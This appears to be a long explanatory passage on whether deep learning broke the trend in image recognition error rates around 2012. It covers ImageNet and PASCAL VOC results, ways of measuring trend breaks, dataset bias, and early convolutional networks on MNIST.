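# Image recognition error rates before and after 2012: was deep learning a break in the trend?

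## What recognition benchmarks measure and how a trend break is defined

Image recognition is the branch of computer vision in which a program names the objects in a photograph. Researchers track its progress by comparing error rates on shared collections of test images. The best-known of these error rates come from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (the "ImageNet contest"), held every year from 2010 to 2017, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The best entry's error rate fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 16.4% in 2012. The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, which worked on a different principle from the winners of 2010 and 2011.

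Histories of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, often start with the 2012 result. It is harder to say whether that result also broke the trend in error rates, because error was already falling before 2012 and kept falling afterwards. The 2012 figure could be a one-time drop, the start of faster progress, or a further step in an acceleration that had begun earlier. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the percentages measure and what would qualify as a break.

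### Benchmarks and their scores

A benchmark consists of a training set, a test set and a scoring rule. A program learns from the training set, which holds images with their correct labels. The test set holds other images, whose labels the organisers keep secret. The secrecy matters because a program can do well on images it has trained on simply by memorising them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest with about 1.2 million training photographs, 100,000 test photographs in most years, and a server that scored the labels each team submitted.

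The simplest score is top-1 error, the share of test images on which a program's most confident guess differs from the official label. The ImageNet contest mainly used top-5 error, in which the program gives five guesses per image and the image counts as a mistake only if all five are wrong. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label, even when it showed several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, with nothing in the image to indicate which fruit the label referred to.

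Suppose a program makes five guesses for each of ten photographs. Its first guess is right on six of them, one of its other four guesses is right on three more, and all five are wrong on the last. Its top-1 error is then 40% and its top-5 error is 10%. Because the two measures give different figures for the same program, a top-1 error from one paper and a top-5 error from another cannot go into the same series. The 25.8% and 16.4% above are both top-5 errors. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

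Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five with wrong labels, about 0.3%. Even a perfect program could therefore have a measured error rate of a few tenths of a percent. This hardly matters when the error rate is 16%, but it is a sizeable part of an error rate of 2%.

In some benchmarks, a program must also locate objects by drawing a box around each one. Because a photograph may contain several objects or none, a plain error rate doesn't fit, and the usual score is mean average precision. The program assigns a confidence to each box, and the scorer checks the boxes from most to least confident. A box normally counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Precision is the share of boxes checked so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all true objects found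 so far.

If a test set contains two dogs, a program might return three "dog" boxes: a correct one, a wrong one, and another correct one. Precision is 1/1 when the program finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second. The average of these, 83%, is the average precision for dogs (benchmarks differ in how they average). If the figure for cats is 57%, mean average precision over the two classes is 70%. Higher scores are better, unlike with error rates.

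### Two ways to build a recognition system

In a feature pipeline, people design the first stages by choosing which properties of an image the program computes, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. The program turns each image into a long list of numbers, called descriptors or features. Only the last stage, a classifier that assigns a category to each list, is trained on labelled examples. The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 were feature pipelines.

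A convolutional network starts from the raw colour values of the image. It slides small filters over the image, passes the results to another layer of filters, and repeats this through several layers before it names a category. Training adjusts all the filters, along with the final classifier, to reduce the network's mistakes on the labelled examples, so nobody writes the filters by hand. AlexNet was a convolutional network with 60 million adjustable numbers.

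### Level jumps, slope changes and discontinuities in years

A trend break is a departure from the course that earlier results had set. It can take more than one form, as an invented benchmark shows. For three years its best error falls by 2 percentage points a year. From year 4 there are three possible continuations:

| Best error (%) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
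| Old trend continues | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 |
| Level jump | 40 | 38 | 36 | 28 | 26 | 24 |
| Slope change | 40 | 38 | 36 | 28 | 20 | 12 |

A level jump is a one-time step, after which the old rate of progress resumes. In the table, error drops by 8 points in year 4 and then goes back to falling by 2 points a year, so it stays 6 points below the old trend. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. In that case, error keeps falling by 8 points a year, and the gap to the old trend grows from 6 points to 12 and then 18.

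Statisticians who study the effects of health policies use the same distinction. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, write it as one equation:

Y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D + noise

Y is the quantity studied, t is time and T is the date of the break. D is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The old trend has slope b1, the level change is b2 and the slope change is b3. For the level jump in the table, b2 is −6 and b3 is 0. For the slope change, b3 is −6, while b2 depends on how the break is dated. It is 0 if the new rate began at year 3 and −6 if the break belongs to year 4. Yearly data cannot show which date is right, so it is best to call any permanent change in the rate a slope change, whether or not it starts with a step.

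A discontinuity in years is the number of years by which a result came earlier than it would have on the old trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, gives the formula in its guide *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The discontinuity equals the progress since the last data point divided by the earlier yearly rate, minus the years that actually passed. In the guide's example, a quantity that has been growing by 2 a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In the invented series, the drop from 36% to 28% is 8 points, or four years of progress at the old rate. It took one year, so the discontinuity is 3 years.

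The level jump and the slope change look identical in year 4, when both series are at 28% and have a discontinuity of 3 years. They first differ in year 5. For the same reason, the ImageNet results from 2010, 2011 and 2012 alone are not enough to tell whether AlexNet brought a one-time drop in error or a faster rate of improvement.

They are also very few. In *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, van Leeuwen, Lugtig and colleagues (2024) give two time points on each side of the break as the bare minimum for estimating both kinds of change, and cite guidelines that ask for six, eight or twelve. The ImageNet contest had two before AlexNet. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so they can't show how far results normally stray from the trend in a given year. Longer series still leave some doubt. Turner and colleagues ran six standard methods on 190 published datasets,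 typically with about 40 time points each, and pairs of methods disagreed on statistical significance in 4% to 25% of cases.

The choice of baseline period also matters, especially if progress was already speeding up. Suppose the error rate in successive years is 40, 39, 37, 34, 30 and 25 percent, so that the yearly drop grows from 1 point to 5. The last result is three months early compared with the previous year's rate of progress, but four years early compared with the first year's. An analyst who used the first year as the baseline would report a discontinuity, even though the final year only continued a steady acceleration. An analyst who updated the baseline every year may never notice that progress has become five times as fast. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of a baseline trend as a separate step in its procedure for spotting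 faster AI progress.

The size of a break can depend heavily on which past trend it is measured against. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) records that the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time against an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a steeper, ever-accelerating curve, and against that curve the ship was 11 to 13 years early.

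### Why the scale matters

The comparison so far treats every one-percentage-point drop in the error rate as equal, which is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* points out that cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is probably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

Analysts therefore often convert the error rate to another scale before looking for a trend. The table compares four scales, where e is the error rate as a fraction (0.02 for 2%). The last column repeats the calculation for year 4 of the invented series on each scale, using the average rate of change over years 1 to 3 as the old trend.

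| Scale | Formula | Gain from 50% to 49% | Gain from 2% to 1% | Discontinuity in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | e | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.0 years |
| Log-odds | log₂((1 − e)/e) | 0.058 | 1.015 | 3.3 years |
| Log error | −log₂(e) | 0.029 | 1 | 3.8 years |
| Reciprocal error | 1/e | 0.041 | 50 | 4.7 years |

On the log error scale, every halving of the error counts as one unit of progress, whether it goes from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. The second improvement in the table is about 34 times as large as the first on this scale. Using another base for the logarithm would change the units but not the number of years. Reciprocal error is the average number of images per mistake, which is 50 at an error of 2% and 100 at 1%. It gives late progress far more weight, making the second improvement 1,225 times as large as the first. Log-odds compare right answers with wrong ones. They behave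 almost exactly like log error at low error rates, because the share of right answers is close to 1, but the two scales diverge at high error rates.

The scale can even determine whether progress seems to speed up or slow down. If an error rate halves every year, from 32% to 16%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, the yearly gains on the raw scale shrink from 16 points to 1, and progress appears to slow. The same error rates form a straight line on the log scale. On the reciprocal scale they curve upwards, because each year's gain is twice that of the year before.

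The right scale depends on how progress would look if nothing unusual happened, which cannot be determined from a short series. AI Impacts regard the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error as more plausible than the raw error. Other researchers prefer log-odds. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, apply them to top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), an analysis of work tasks, assumes that the log-odds of success rise in a straight line with a model's release date. The usual justification is that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build their measure of AI capability on such a curve, which becomes a straight line on the log-odds scale. They add that faulty questions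 can keep scores below 100%, in which case the line flattens early on any of these scales. Log-odds are therefore a sensible default, but this does not establish that ImageNet errors were following a straight line on that scale before 2012.

Top-5 error can also hide gradual progress. It treats a correct label ranked sixth the same as one ranked six-hundredth, so a program can improve on an image for some time before its score changes. Researchers have debated a similar problem with language models, where an all-or-nothing score may jump while the underlying probabilities rise smoothly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some of those jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures. The effect is probably weaker for ImageNet, because the correct labels for its 100,000 test images enter the top five at different times,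 and averaging over the images smooths out the jumps.

### A jump, a new rate and a surprise

People who disagree about 2012 are sometimes answering different questions.

Testing whether the error rate changed abruptly in 2012 means comparing a single result, AlexNet's, with the trend before it. The random choice of test images adds almost no uncertainty, since Russakovsky and colleagues put AlexNet's error between 16.0% and 16.8% with 99.9% confidence. The uncertainty comes mainly from the earlier trend and the scale used to measure error.

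Only later results can show whether the rate of progress changed, and the rate can change without a large jump. The first jet-propelled car came just before land speed records began to rise by 164 miles per hour a year, up from 1.8, but AI Impacts found no record more than ten years ahead of a straight-line trend through the whole series. In superconductors, by contrast, a material from 1987 raised the highest known working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress in a single jump, and the yearly gain then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

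Whether experts were surprised depends on what they expected, and expectations rest on more than past error rates. AI Impacts reserves "robust" for results that clearly depart from a well-established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a result can be years ahead of the best-guess trend line without giving anyone much reason for surprise. A specialist may also have expected lower error but still be surprised by the kind of program that achieved it. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point" when they describe the entrants' methods, and report a "steady reduction of error every year" when they chart the winning scores.

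## Hand-engineered features and their benchmark record, 1999 to 2012

For most of the decade before AlexNet, the leading image recognition programs were pipelines built on hand-engineered features. Any claim of a break in 2012 depends on the trend in their results. The fullest record comes from the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge (PASCAL VOC), an EU-funded contest that ran every year from 2005 to 2012. Its two main tasks were classification, which meant deciding whether a photograph contains, say, a dog, and detection, which also meant drawing a box around the dog. Scores in both tasks rose for years, but by 2012 detection had almost stopped improving, while classification was still getting better.

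### From photograph to label

A colour photograph of a bicycle, 480 pixels wide and 360 high, consists of 518,400 numbers, three for each pixel. These numbers are a poor basis for recognising the bicycle, because nearly all of them change when the sun comes out or the camera moves a little. A feature pipeline replaces them, step by step, with numbers that change less.

The first step describes small patches of the image. The best-known descriptor is SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999. At each pixel of a patch, the program measures how strongly the brightness changes and in which direction. It then divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and adds up the changes in each cell, separately for eight directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Because the program adds up changes over whole cells, an edge can shift by a pixel or two without changing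 the numbers much. Finally, the program rescales the numbers to remove differences in contrast.

Lowe's method describes only distinctive points, such as corners and blobs. Many later pipelines instead describe patches on a regular grid. With patches 16 pixels wide, spaced 8 pixels apart, the bicycle photograph has 59 × 44 = 2,596 patches, described by about 332,000 numbers in total.

In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs applied a similar idea to whole objects with HOG (histograms of oriented gradients). Their program divides a window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, measures edge strength in nine directions in each cell, and rescales the results in overlapping blocks of four cells. A pedestrian window of 64 by 128 pixels has 7 × 15 blocks with 36 numbers each, or 3,780 numbers in total. HOG records where each edge lies, so it captures an object's outline. This makes it useful for detection,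 but the rigid outline fits badly when an object bends or turns.

For classification, the program still has to turn thousands of SIFT descriptors into one list of fixed length. The usual solution was the bag of visual words, which computer vision researchers borrowed from text analysis in 2003 and 2004. The program groups the descriptors from the training images into, for example, 1,000 clusters, and the centre of each cluster serves as a "visual word". One word might correspond to thin dark bars and another to a brick texture. For a new photograph, such as the one of the bicycle, the program assigns every patch to the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs, which produces a list of 1,000 counts.

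Such a list stays much the same when the bicycle moves to another part of the picture or a lamp post hides a few patches, but it contains no information about layout. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues examined the mistakes of five leading entries from 2007. The five bicycle-free photographs that these programs ranked as most likely to contain a bicycle all showed birds on branches. Branches and bicycle frames both consist of thin bars, so their word counts are similar. For chairs, the top mistakes were indoor scenes without a chair, which suggests that the programs had learned to recognise rooms.

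Spatial pyramids, which Svetlana Lazebnik and colleagues proposed in 2006, restore some of the layout. The program counts the words in the whole image, then in each quarter, then in each sixteenth. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 sets of counts, or 21,000 numbers. A classifier can learn from these that sky usually lies above and road below, but the divisions are too coarse to show how the parts of a small object fit together. Several of the best VOC entries in 2007 used spatial information of this kind. They also combined more types of descriptor than their rivals, so the contest results don't show how much each addition contributed.

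Another weakness of counting is that it ignores how a patch differs from the word it is assigned to. Suppose each descriptor were a single number and the vocabulary had two words, at 0 and 10. One image has patches at 1, 1 and 9, and another has patches at −1, −1 and 11. Both have two patches near the first word and one near the second, so their counts are identical. But the average differences from the two words are +1 and −1 in the first image, and −1 and +1 in the second.

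Fisher vectors, which Florent Perronnin and Christopher Dance of Xerox applied to images in 2007, record these differences. For each word and each dimension of the descriptor, they store the average offset of the patches and a measure of their spread. With 256 words and descriptors shortened to 64 numbers, an image becomes a list of 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers. This list is more than 30 times as long as the earlier one, though the vocabulary is about a quarter the size.

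The Xerox entry in VOC 2007 came first in one of the 20 classes and third in 17, with a smaller set of features than the two entries that usually beat it. *Semantic Contexts and Fisher Vectors*, which describes an entry in a 2011 photo annotation contest, reports a gain of about 4% in mean average precision from combining Fisher vectors with bag-of-words counts.

The last step is the classifier, usually a support vector machine. In its linear form, it multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Training chooses the weights that separate photographs with bicycles from the rest by the widest possible margin. Linear classifiers work poorly on plain word counts, so most VOC entries in 2007 used a slower kind that compares each new image with stored training images. Richer encodings made the faster linear kind competitive, which helped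 greatly with large training sets. NEC and the University of Illinois together won the first ImageNet contest in 2010, and Xerox won the second in 2011. Both winners came from groups that had already tried such encodings in VOC.

### Finding objects with movable parts

The standard detection method slid a window across the image at many positions and sizes and classified the contents each time. From 2008 the leading method of this type was the deformable part model of Pedro Felzenszwalb, David McAllester and Deva Ramanan. It combines a coarse HOG template for the whole object with finer templates for its parts, and each part can move a little relative to the whole.

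To score a window, the program adds the match scores of the whole-object template and the parts, then subtracts a penalty for each part that is out of place. Suppose the whole-object template for a bicycle scores 2.0. The front wheel scores 1.5 with a penalty of 0.3, and the rear wheel scores 1.2 with a penalty of 0.1. The total is 2.0 + (1.5 − 0.3) + (1.2 − 0.1) = 4.3. For each window, the program uses the part positions that give the highest total. The model can therefore recognise a bicycle seen at a slight angle, which a single rigid template might miss. Training requires only a box around each whole object, because the program works out the positions of the parts.

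*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by the contest's organisers, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, calls this the reference method for detection from 2008 to 2012. Felzenszwalb's teams were joint winners in 2008 and 2009, and other groups built on the code they released. The 2010 winner, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, added texture features and information about the surrounding scene. The 2012 winner, from the University of Amsterdam, dropped the sliding window. Its program divided the image into regions in several ways and used those regions to propose boxes that might contain an object. With far fewer boxes to check, it could compute a bag-of-words description and a spatial pyramid for each one.

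### Why Caltech-101 is a weak guide

Caltech-101, which appeared in 2004, was a popular classification benchmark of the period. It has 101 object categories, with one object per image. Its makers wanted to test how well programs learn from a few examples, so accuracy depends on the number of training images per category. Results that use different numbers of training images cannot be combined into one series.

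The images are also unusually easy, because they have little background clutter or variation in pose and the makers aligned them by hand. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a standard bag-of-words program to recognise cars using Caltech-101 images. Its average precision was 96.9% on other Caltech-101 images and 26.7% on images from five other collections. They concluded that Caltech-101 "should have been retired long ago", and noted that other researchers had argued as much in 2006. A higher score on this benchmark may mean only that a program has adapted to centred, tidy pictures, so it is poor evidence of whether progress in recognising ordinary photographs was speeding up.

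### The PASCAL VOC results

PASCAL VOC used ordinary photographs, and from 2007 it took all of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The contest had four classes in 2005, ten in 2006 and twenty from 2007, including people, cats, buses, chairs and potted plants. The organisers replaced the classification score in 2007, partly because many entries had passed 95% on the old one and it no longer separated them well. From then on both tasks used mean average precision. The scores from 2005 and 2006 therefore do not belong in the same series as the later ones.

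The best classification entry of 2007, from the French research institute INRIA, averaged 59.4% over the twenty classes. The 2012 winner, a team led by the National University of Singapore, averaged 82.2%, a gain of 4.6 percentage points a year. The gap to a perfect score more than halved, from 40.6 to 17.8 points.

The methods changed gradually over this period. In 2009 the winning team, from NEC and the University of Illinois, represented each patch with several visual words instead of one. The 2010 winner combined visual-word counts with the output of an object detector. In 2012 the Singapore team still started from visual words and a spatial pyramid, but it divided classes into subtypes, such as different kinds of chair, and used a detector to indicate where in the image to look.

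Lecture slides from the University of Washington chart the best detection score in each year. The first and last scores agree with the averages of the organisers' class scores, which were 17.1% in 2007 and 40.9% in 2012.

| Year | Best detection score (%) | Gain (points) | Gap to 100% | Change in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 17 | – | 83 | Twenty classes for the first time |
| 2008 | 23 | 6 | 77 | Entirely new photographs |
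| 2009 | 28 | 5 | 72 | Photographs added to those of 2008 |
| 2010 | 37 | 9 | 63 | Photographs added; new formula for average precision |
| 2011 | 41 | 4 | 59 | Photographs added |
| 2012 | 41 | 0 | 59 | Same photographs as in 2011 |

Progress varied greatly between classes. The best detection score for cats rose from 24.0% in 2007 to 53.6% in 2012, and the best for people from 22.1% to 46.1%. The best score for cars, which researchers had studied for much longer, rose only from 43.2% to 49.3%.

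### Was progress speeding up or stalling?

Detection scores rose by an average of 6.7 percentage points a year from 2007 to 2010, and by 2 points a year from 2010 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the 2012 winner would have scored about 50%, but it scored 41%. Progress also slowed when measured as the percentage reduction in the gap to a perfect score. That gap shrank by about 9% a year up to 2010, and at that rate the 2012 score would have been about 48%.

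The early gains are somewhat exaggerated, because the strongest team of 2007, a group from Oxford, did not enter every class. It won all six classes it attempted, but only teams that entered all twenty have a comparable average. Averaging the best result in each class from any team gives 23.3% for 2007 and 42.8% for 2012. The same average for 2010 must be at least as high as that year's winning score of about 37%. On this measure, detection improved by at least 4.5 points a year from 2007 to 2010 and by at most 3 points a year from 2010 to 2012, so there was still a slowdown, but a smaller one. The 9-point gain of 2010 is also somewhat uncertain, because the organisers changed the formula for average precision that year.

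Another check is to compare scores on the same test set over time. Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* reproduces published detection scores for programs that used only the contest's own training images. On the VOC 2010 test set, the best score rose from 36.8% in 2010 to 39.7% in 2013, or about 1 point a year. On the VOC 2007 test set, it rose from 35.4% in a 2010 paper to 41.7% in 2013, or at least 2 points a year, with one higher score of 43.7% in 2012.

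The 2010 figures are probably the better guide. The organisers had published the correct answers for the 2007 test images, and Everingham and colleagues mention some evidence that researchers used them to tune their programs. From 2008 the organisers kept the answers secret and limited how often a team could submit results for earlier years.

The Washington slides describe the period as one of "increasing complexity & plateau" and call the later winners "Kitchen-sink approaches". The lecturer used the chart to introduce a convolutional network that scored much higher, so "plateau" was a judgement made in hindsight, and it suited the lecturer's argument. The description does fit 2011 and 2012, when the photographs were the same and the score did not change.

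Researchers were worried about incremental work before the plateau. In their 2008 slides, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues pointed out that 17 classification methods in the previous year's contest had been "bag of words", and asked: "Are we encouraging incremental research?" In 2011 Torralba and Efros reported a worry that research was "becoming too incremental", because a completely new approach would at first lose to older methods that people had tuned for years. If that worry was justified, the contest itself may have contributed to the plateau. Flat scores would then show only that small changes to the winning method had stopped improving results, not that hand-designed features had reached their limit.

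The organisers judged the results more favourably. In the retrospective, Everingham and colleagues list a "steady increase in performance over all the three main challenges" among the contest's successes. The third challenge was segmentation, in which a program assigns every pixel to a class. To compare the years fairly, the organisers scored all entries from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 test images. In classification, the best score improved over that period in all twenty classes, though not every year. In detection, it improved in most classes, but the trend was weaker. The overall detection score was still 28% in 2009, so it could have risen over the whole period and still stalled at the end.

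Classification, however, kept improving. The 2012 winner beat the winning scores of 2011 in 19 of the 20 classes, on the same set of photographs. Further gains were also possible. When the organisers combined the outputs of all the 2012 entries, average precision over the 20 classes rose by 3 to 4 points, nearly as much as in a typical year of the contest. Segmentation improved too. The 2012 winner scored about 4 points higher than the previous year's, although it had over 30% more training images.

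AlexNet won a classification contest, and the plateau in detection cannot show that progress in classification had stalled by 2012. The VOC classification results suggest that it was continuing, but they do not establish that it was accelerating. The gain of 4.6 points a year is a five-year average, and the organisers describe the rise over that period as gradual.

The 2012 result also depended heavily on one team. The Singapore group, using hand-designed features, finished nearly 8 points ahead of the runner-up, which averaged 74.3%.

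### Changing photographs and few classes

Early VOC results are hard to compare across years because the photographs changed each year. To test how much this mattered, the organisers asked the 2007 teams to also run their programs on the 2006 test images. Over the ten classes that the two contests shared, the best of the nine 2007 programs tested reached a median average precision of 62.1%, compared with 74.5% for the best 2006 program on the same images.

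Everingham and colleagues suggest that the field's apparent loss of 12 points in a year came from a difference in training photographs. The 2007 programs had learned from 2007 photographs, while the 2006 programs had learned from photographs much like those in the 2006 test. Some of the 2006 pictures came from a Microsoft collection in which the objects were large, central and well lit. Because a change of photographs could outweigh a year of progress, the gains in 2008 and earlier are less reliable than later ones.

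Keeping the old images each year from 2009 onwards solved this problem but also gave teams more training data. They had 7,054 training images in 2009 and 11,540 in 2011, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra images. That part was probably small, because Torralba and Efros found that performance rises only with the logarithm of the number of training images, so an increase of about 60% should have little effect.

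The training sets were also small by later standards. The 2012 set had 11,540 images, about a hundredth as many as the training set in the ImageNet contest. A separate track of VOC allowed outside training data, but nobody entered it for classification in 2007, and the only classification entry in 2012 finished far behind the winner. The VOC record therefore shows what feature pipelines could do with several thousand photographs, but gives little evidence of how they would have performed with a million.

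Programs are hard to rank on only twenty classes because results differ so much from class to class. In 2007 the best classification score was 85.9% for people and 33.1% for bottles. Everingham and colleagues compared the entries by their average rank over the classes and found no statistically significant difference among the top six. According to Torralba and Efros, the same kind of test found no significant difference among the top eight entries of 2010. A gain of a point or two over the previous year's winner is therefore weak evidence of progress, but the rise in classification scores from 59% to 82% is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

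VOC's photographs also differ from those in the ImageNet contest. ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 contest found that the labelled object fills 36% of the image on average, compared with 24% in VOC. Copying a box from one random example to another image of the same class locates the object 20.8% of the time in ImageNet and 8.8% of the time in VOC. ImageNet's difficulty lay more in telling apart a thousand categories, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. The rate of progress in one contest therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

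### Dataset bias

Torralba and Efros raised a broader objection, that programs may score well on a benchmark by learning the peculiarities of its images. In a test called "Name That Dataset", they trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve well-known collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Differences in subject matter, such as city streets or countryside, explain part of this. But when they used only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, the classifier still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars also differed between collections. ImageNet had many racing cars, for example, and Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side.

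They then trained car classifiers on six collections and tested each one on all six. Average precision was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they did not. The size of the drop varied a great deal:

| Training images | Same collection (%) | Other five collections (%) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
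| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |

PASCAL VOC does well in this comparison, partly because its own test images are harder than most. Another experiment kept VOC's pictures of cars but took the pictures without cars from all six collections, and the average precision of a VOC-trained car detector fell from 56.3% to 47.1%. These results show that a VOC score overstates performance on photographs from elsewhere, but they do not measure how much the contest winners would have lost, because Torralba and Efros used standard programs and small training sets. A year later, *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) called the problem "now well-known" among computer vision researchers.

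A constant bias would affect the level of the scores but not their trend. If programs adapted more closely to a benchmark each year, which Torralba and Efros call "creeping overfitting", the scores would overstate the rate of progress before 2012, and a comparison with that trend would understate any break. Secret test answers and limits on submissions reduced this risk in VOC from 2008 onwards but did not remove it, because each year's teams still knew which methods had won the year before.

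## Convolutional networks on smaller benchmarks, 1998 to mid-2012

While feature pipelines dominated PASCAL VOC, a few research groups kept working on convolutional networks, mostly with small images of digits, toys and road signs. Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Labs published an influential design in 1998. From 2010, Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, set several records with larger networks. If error rates on these benchmarks had already begun falling faster before September 2012, AlexNet may have extended an existing change to a bigger contest rather than started one.

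### How a convolutional network works

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) argued in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that the accuracy of a feature pipeline depends largely on how well people choose the features, and that people must choose again for every new problem. Their alternative was LeNet-5, a convolutional network that takes a 32 by 32 pixel image of a handwritten character as input.

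The first layer has six filters, each with a 5 by 5 grid of weights and one extra number, the bias. At every position in the image, the network multiplies the 25 pixels under a filter by the 25 weights and adds up the results. Each filter's output is a map of where a certain pattern occurs, such as the end of a stroke. Each map has 28 by 28 positions, so the six maps hold 4,704 values.

A filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so the layer has only 6 × 26 = 156 adjustable numbers. If each of the 4,704 values had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need about 4.8 million. Sharing weights also lets a filter trained to detect a corner in one place detect it anywhere.

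The next step, pooling, makes the maps coarser. LeNet-5 averages each 2 by 2 block of values, while many later networks keep only the largest value in the block. Suppose a row of pixels is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and a filter has the weights −1 and +1, so it responds to a change from dark to light. Its outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, and keeping the larger value in each pair gives 0 and 1. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 1, but the pooled values are still 0 and 1. If it moves one pixel to the left instead, the pooled values change to 1 and 0. Pooling therefore reduces the effect of small shifts but doesn't remove it.

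Later layers apply new filters to the pooled maps, combining simple patterns into larger ones. For example, a stroke end at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and another stroke end near the bottom suggest a 7. LeNet-5 has 345,308 connections but only about 60,000 adjustable numbers.

Training sets these numbers by backpropagation. The weights start at random values. The network processes a training image, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the correct label. The algorithm then works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It adjusts every weight w by a small step:

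new w = w − s · ∂L/∂w

For a shared weight w, the derivative of the loss L, ∂L/∂w, is the sum of the contributions from every position where the filter is applied. If three positions contribute 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, the derivative is 0.6, and a step size of 0.01 lowers the weight by 0.006. Training LeNet-5 took 20 passes through its 60,000 training images.

### Why graphics processors mattered

Many researchers believed that backpropagation did not work well in networks with many layers. The correction signal tends to shrink exponentially as it passes back through the layers, so the early layers hardly change. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* whether such networks really failed or only needed more training than anyone had given them.

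They tested this on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip designed for video games. A GPU performs many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks because most of their calculations are multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another. Researchers using a GPU had to express their calculations as graphics operations until 2007, when the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs.

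Unlike a convolutional network, the 2010 network connected each unit to every unit in the next layer, which gave it 12.1 million weights. Training took 114.5 hours on a GPU, which ran the main training routines 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The ordinary processor would have needed about half a year. To stop the network from memorising the training digits, the program rotated, stretched and bent them slightly differently in each pass. The network beat all published results on handwritten digits, and Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

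*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) presents a GPU program for convolutional networks and reports that it ran 10 to 60 times as fast as a program on an ordinary processor. For one large network, a single pass through the training images took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. This speed made it practical to compare many designs. On handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) had an error rate of 1.02%, and one with seven had 0.35%.

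### Handwritten digits

The digits came from MNIST, a benchmark that LeCun's group assembled from the handwriting of US census employees and high-school students. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so an error rate of 0.7% means 70 misclassified digits. Its test labels were public, unlike those of the later VOC test sets, so researchers had more room to tune their programs to the test set.

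| Year | Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Support vector machine | 0.8 |
| 1998 | Three convolutional networks combined | 0.7 |
| 2002 | Support vector machine | 0.56 |
| 2003 | Convolutional network, distorted training images | 0.40 |
| 2006 | Convolutional network, first trained without labels | 0.39 |
| 2010 | Plain network on a GPU | 0.35 |
| 2011 | Seven plain networks combined | 0.31 |
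| 2011 | Seven convolutional networks combined | 0.27 |
| 2012 | 35 convolutional networks combined | 0.23 |

Convolutional networks were competitive from the start, but their lead in 1998 was no larger than the uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points that LeCun and colleagues gave for their error rates. Support vector machines took the lead in 2002, and convolutional networks regained it in 2003. Those support vector machines worked on pixels rather than hand-designed features. Shape contexts, a hand-designed way of describing outlines, had an error rate of 0.63% in 2002, according to Eckersley and Nasser. Convolutional networks have had lower error rates than that since 2003.

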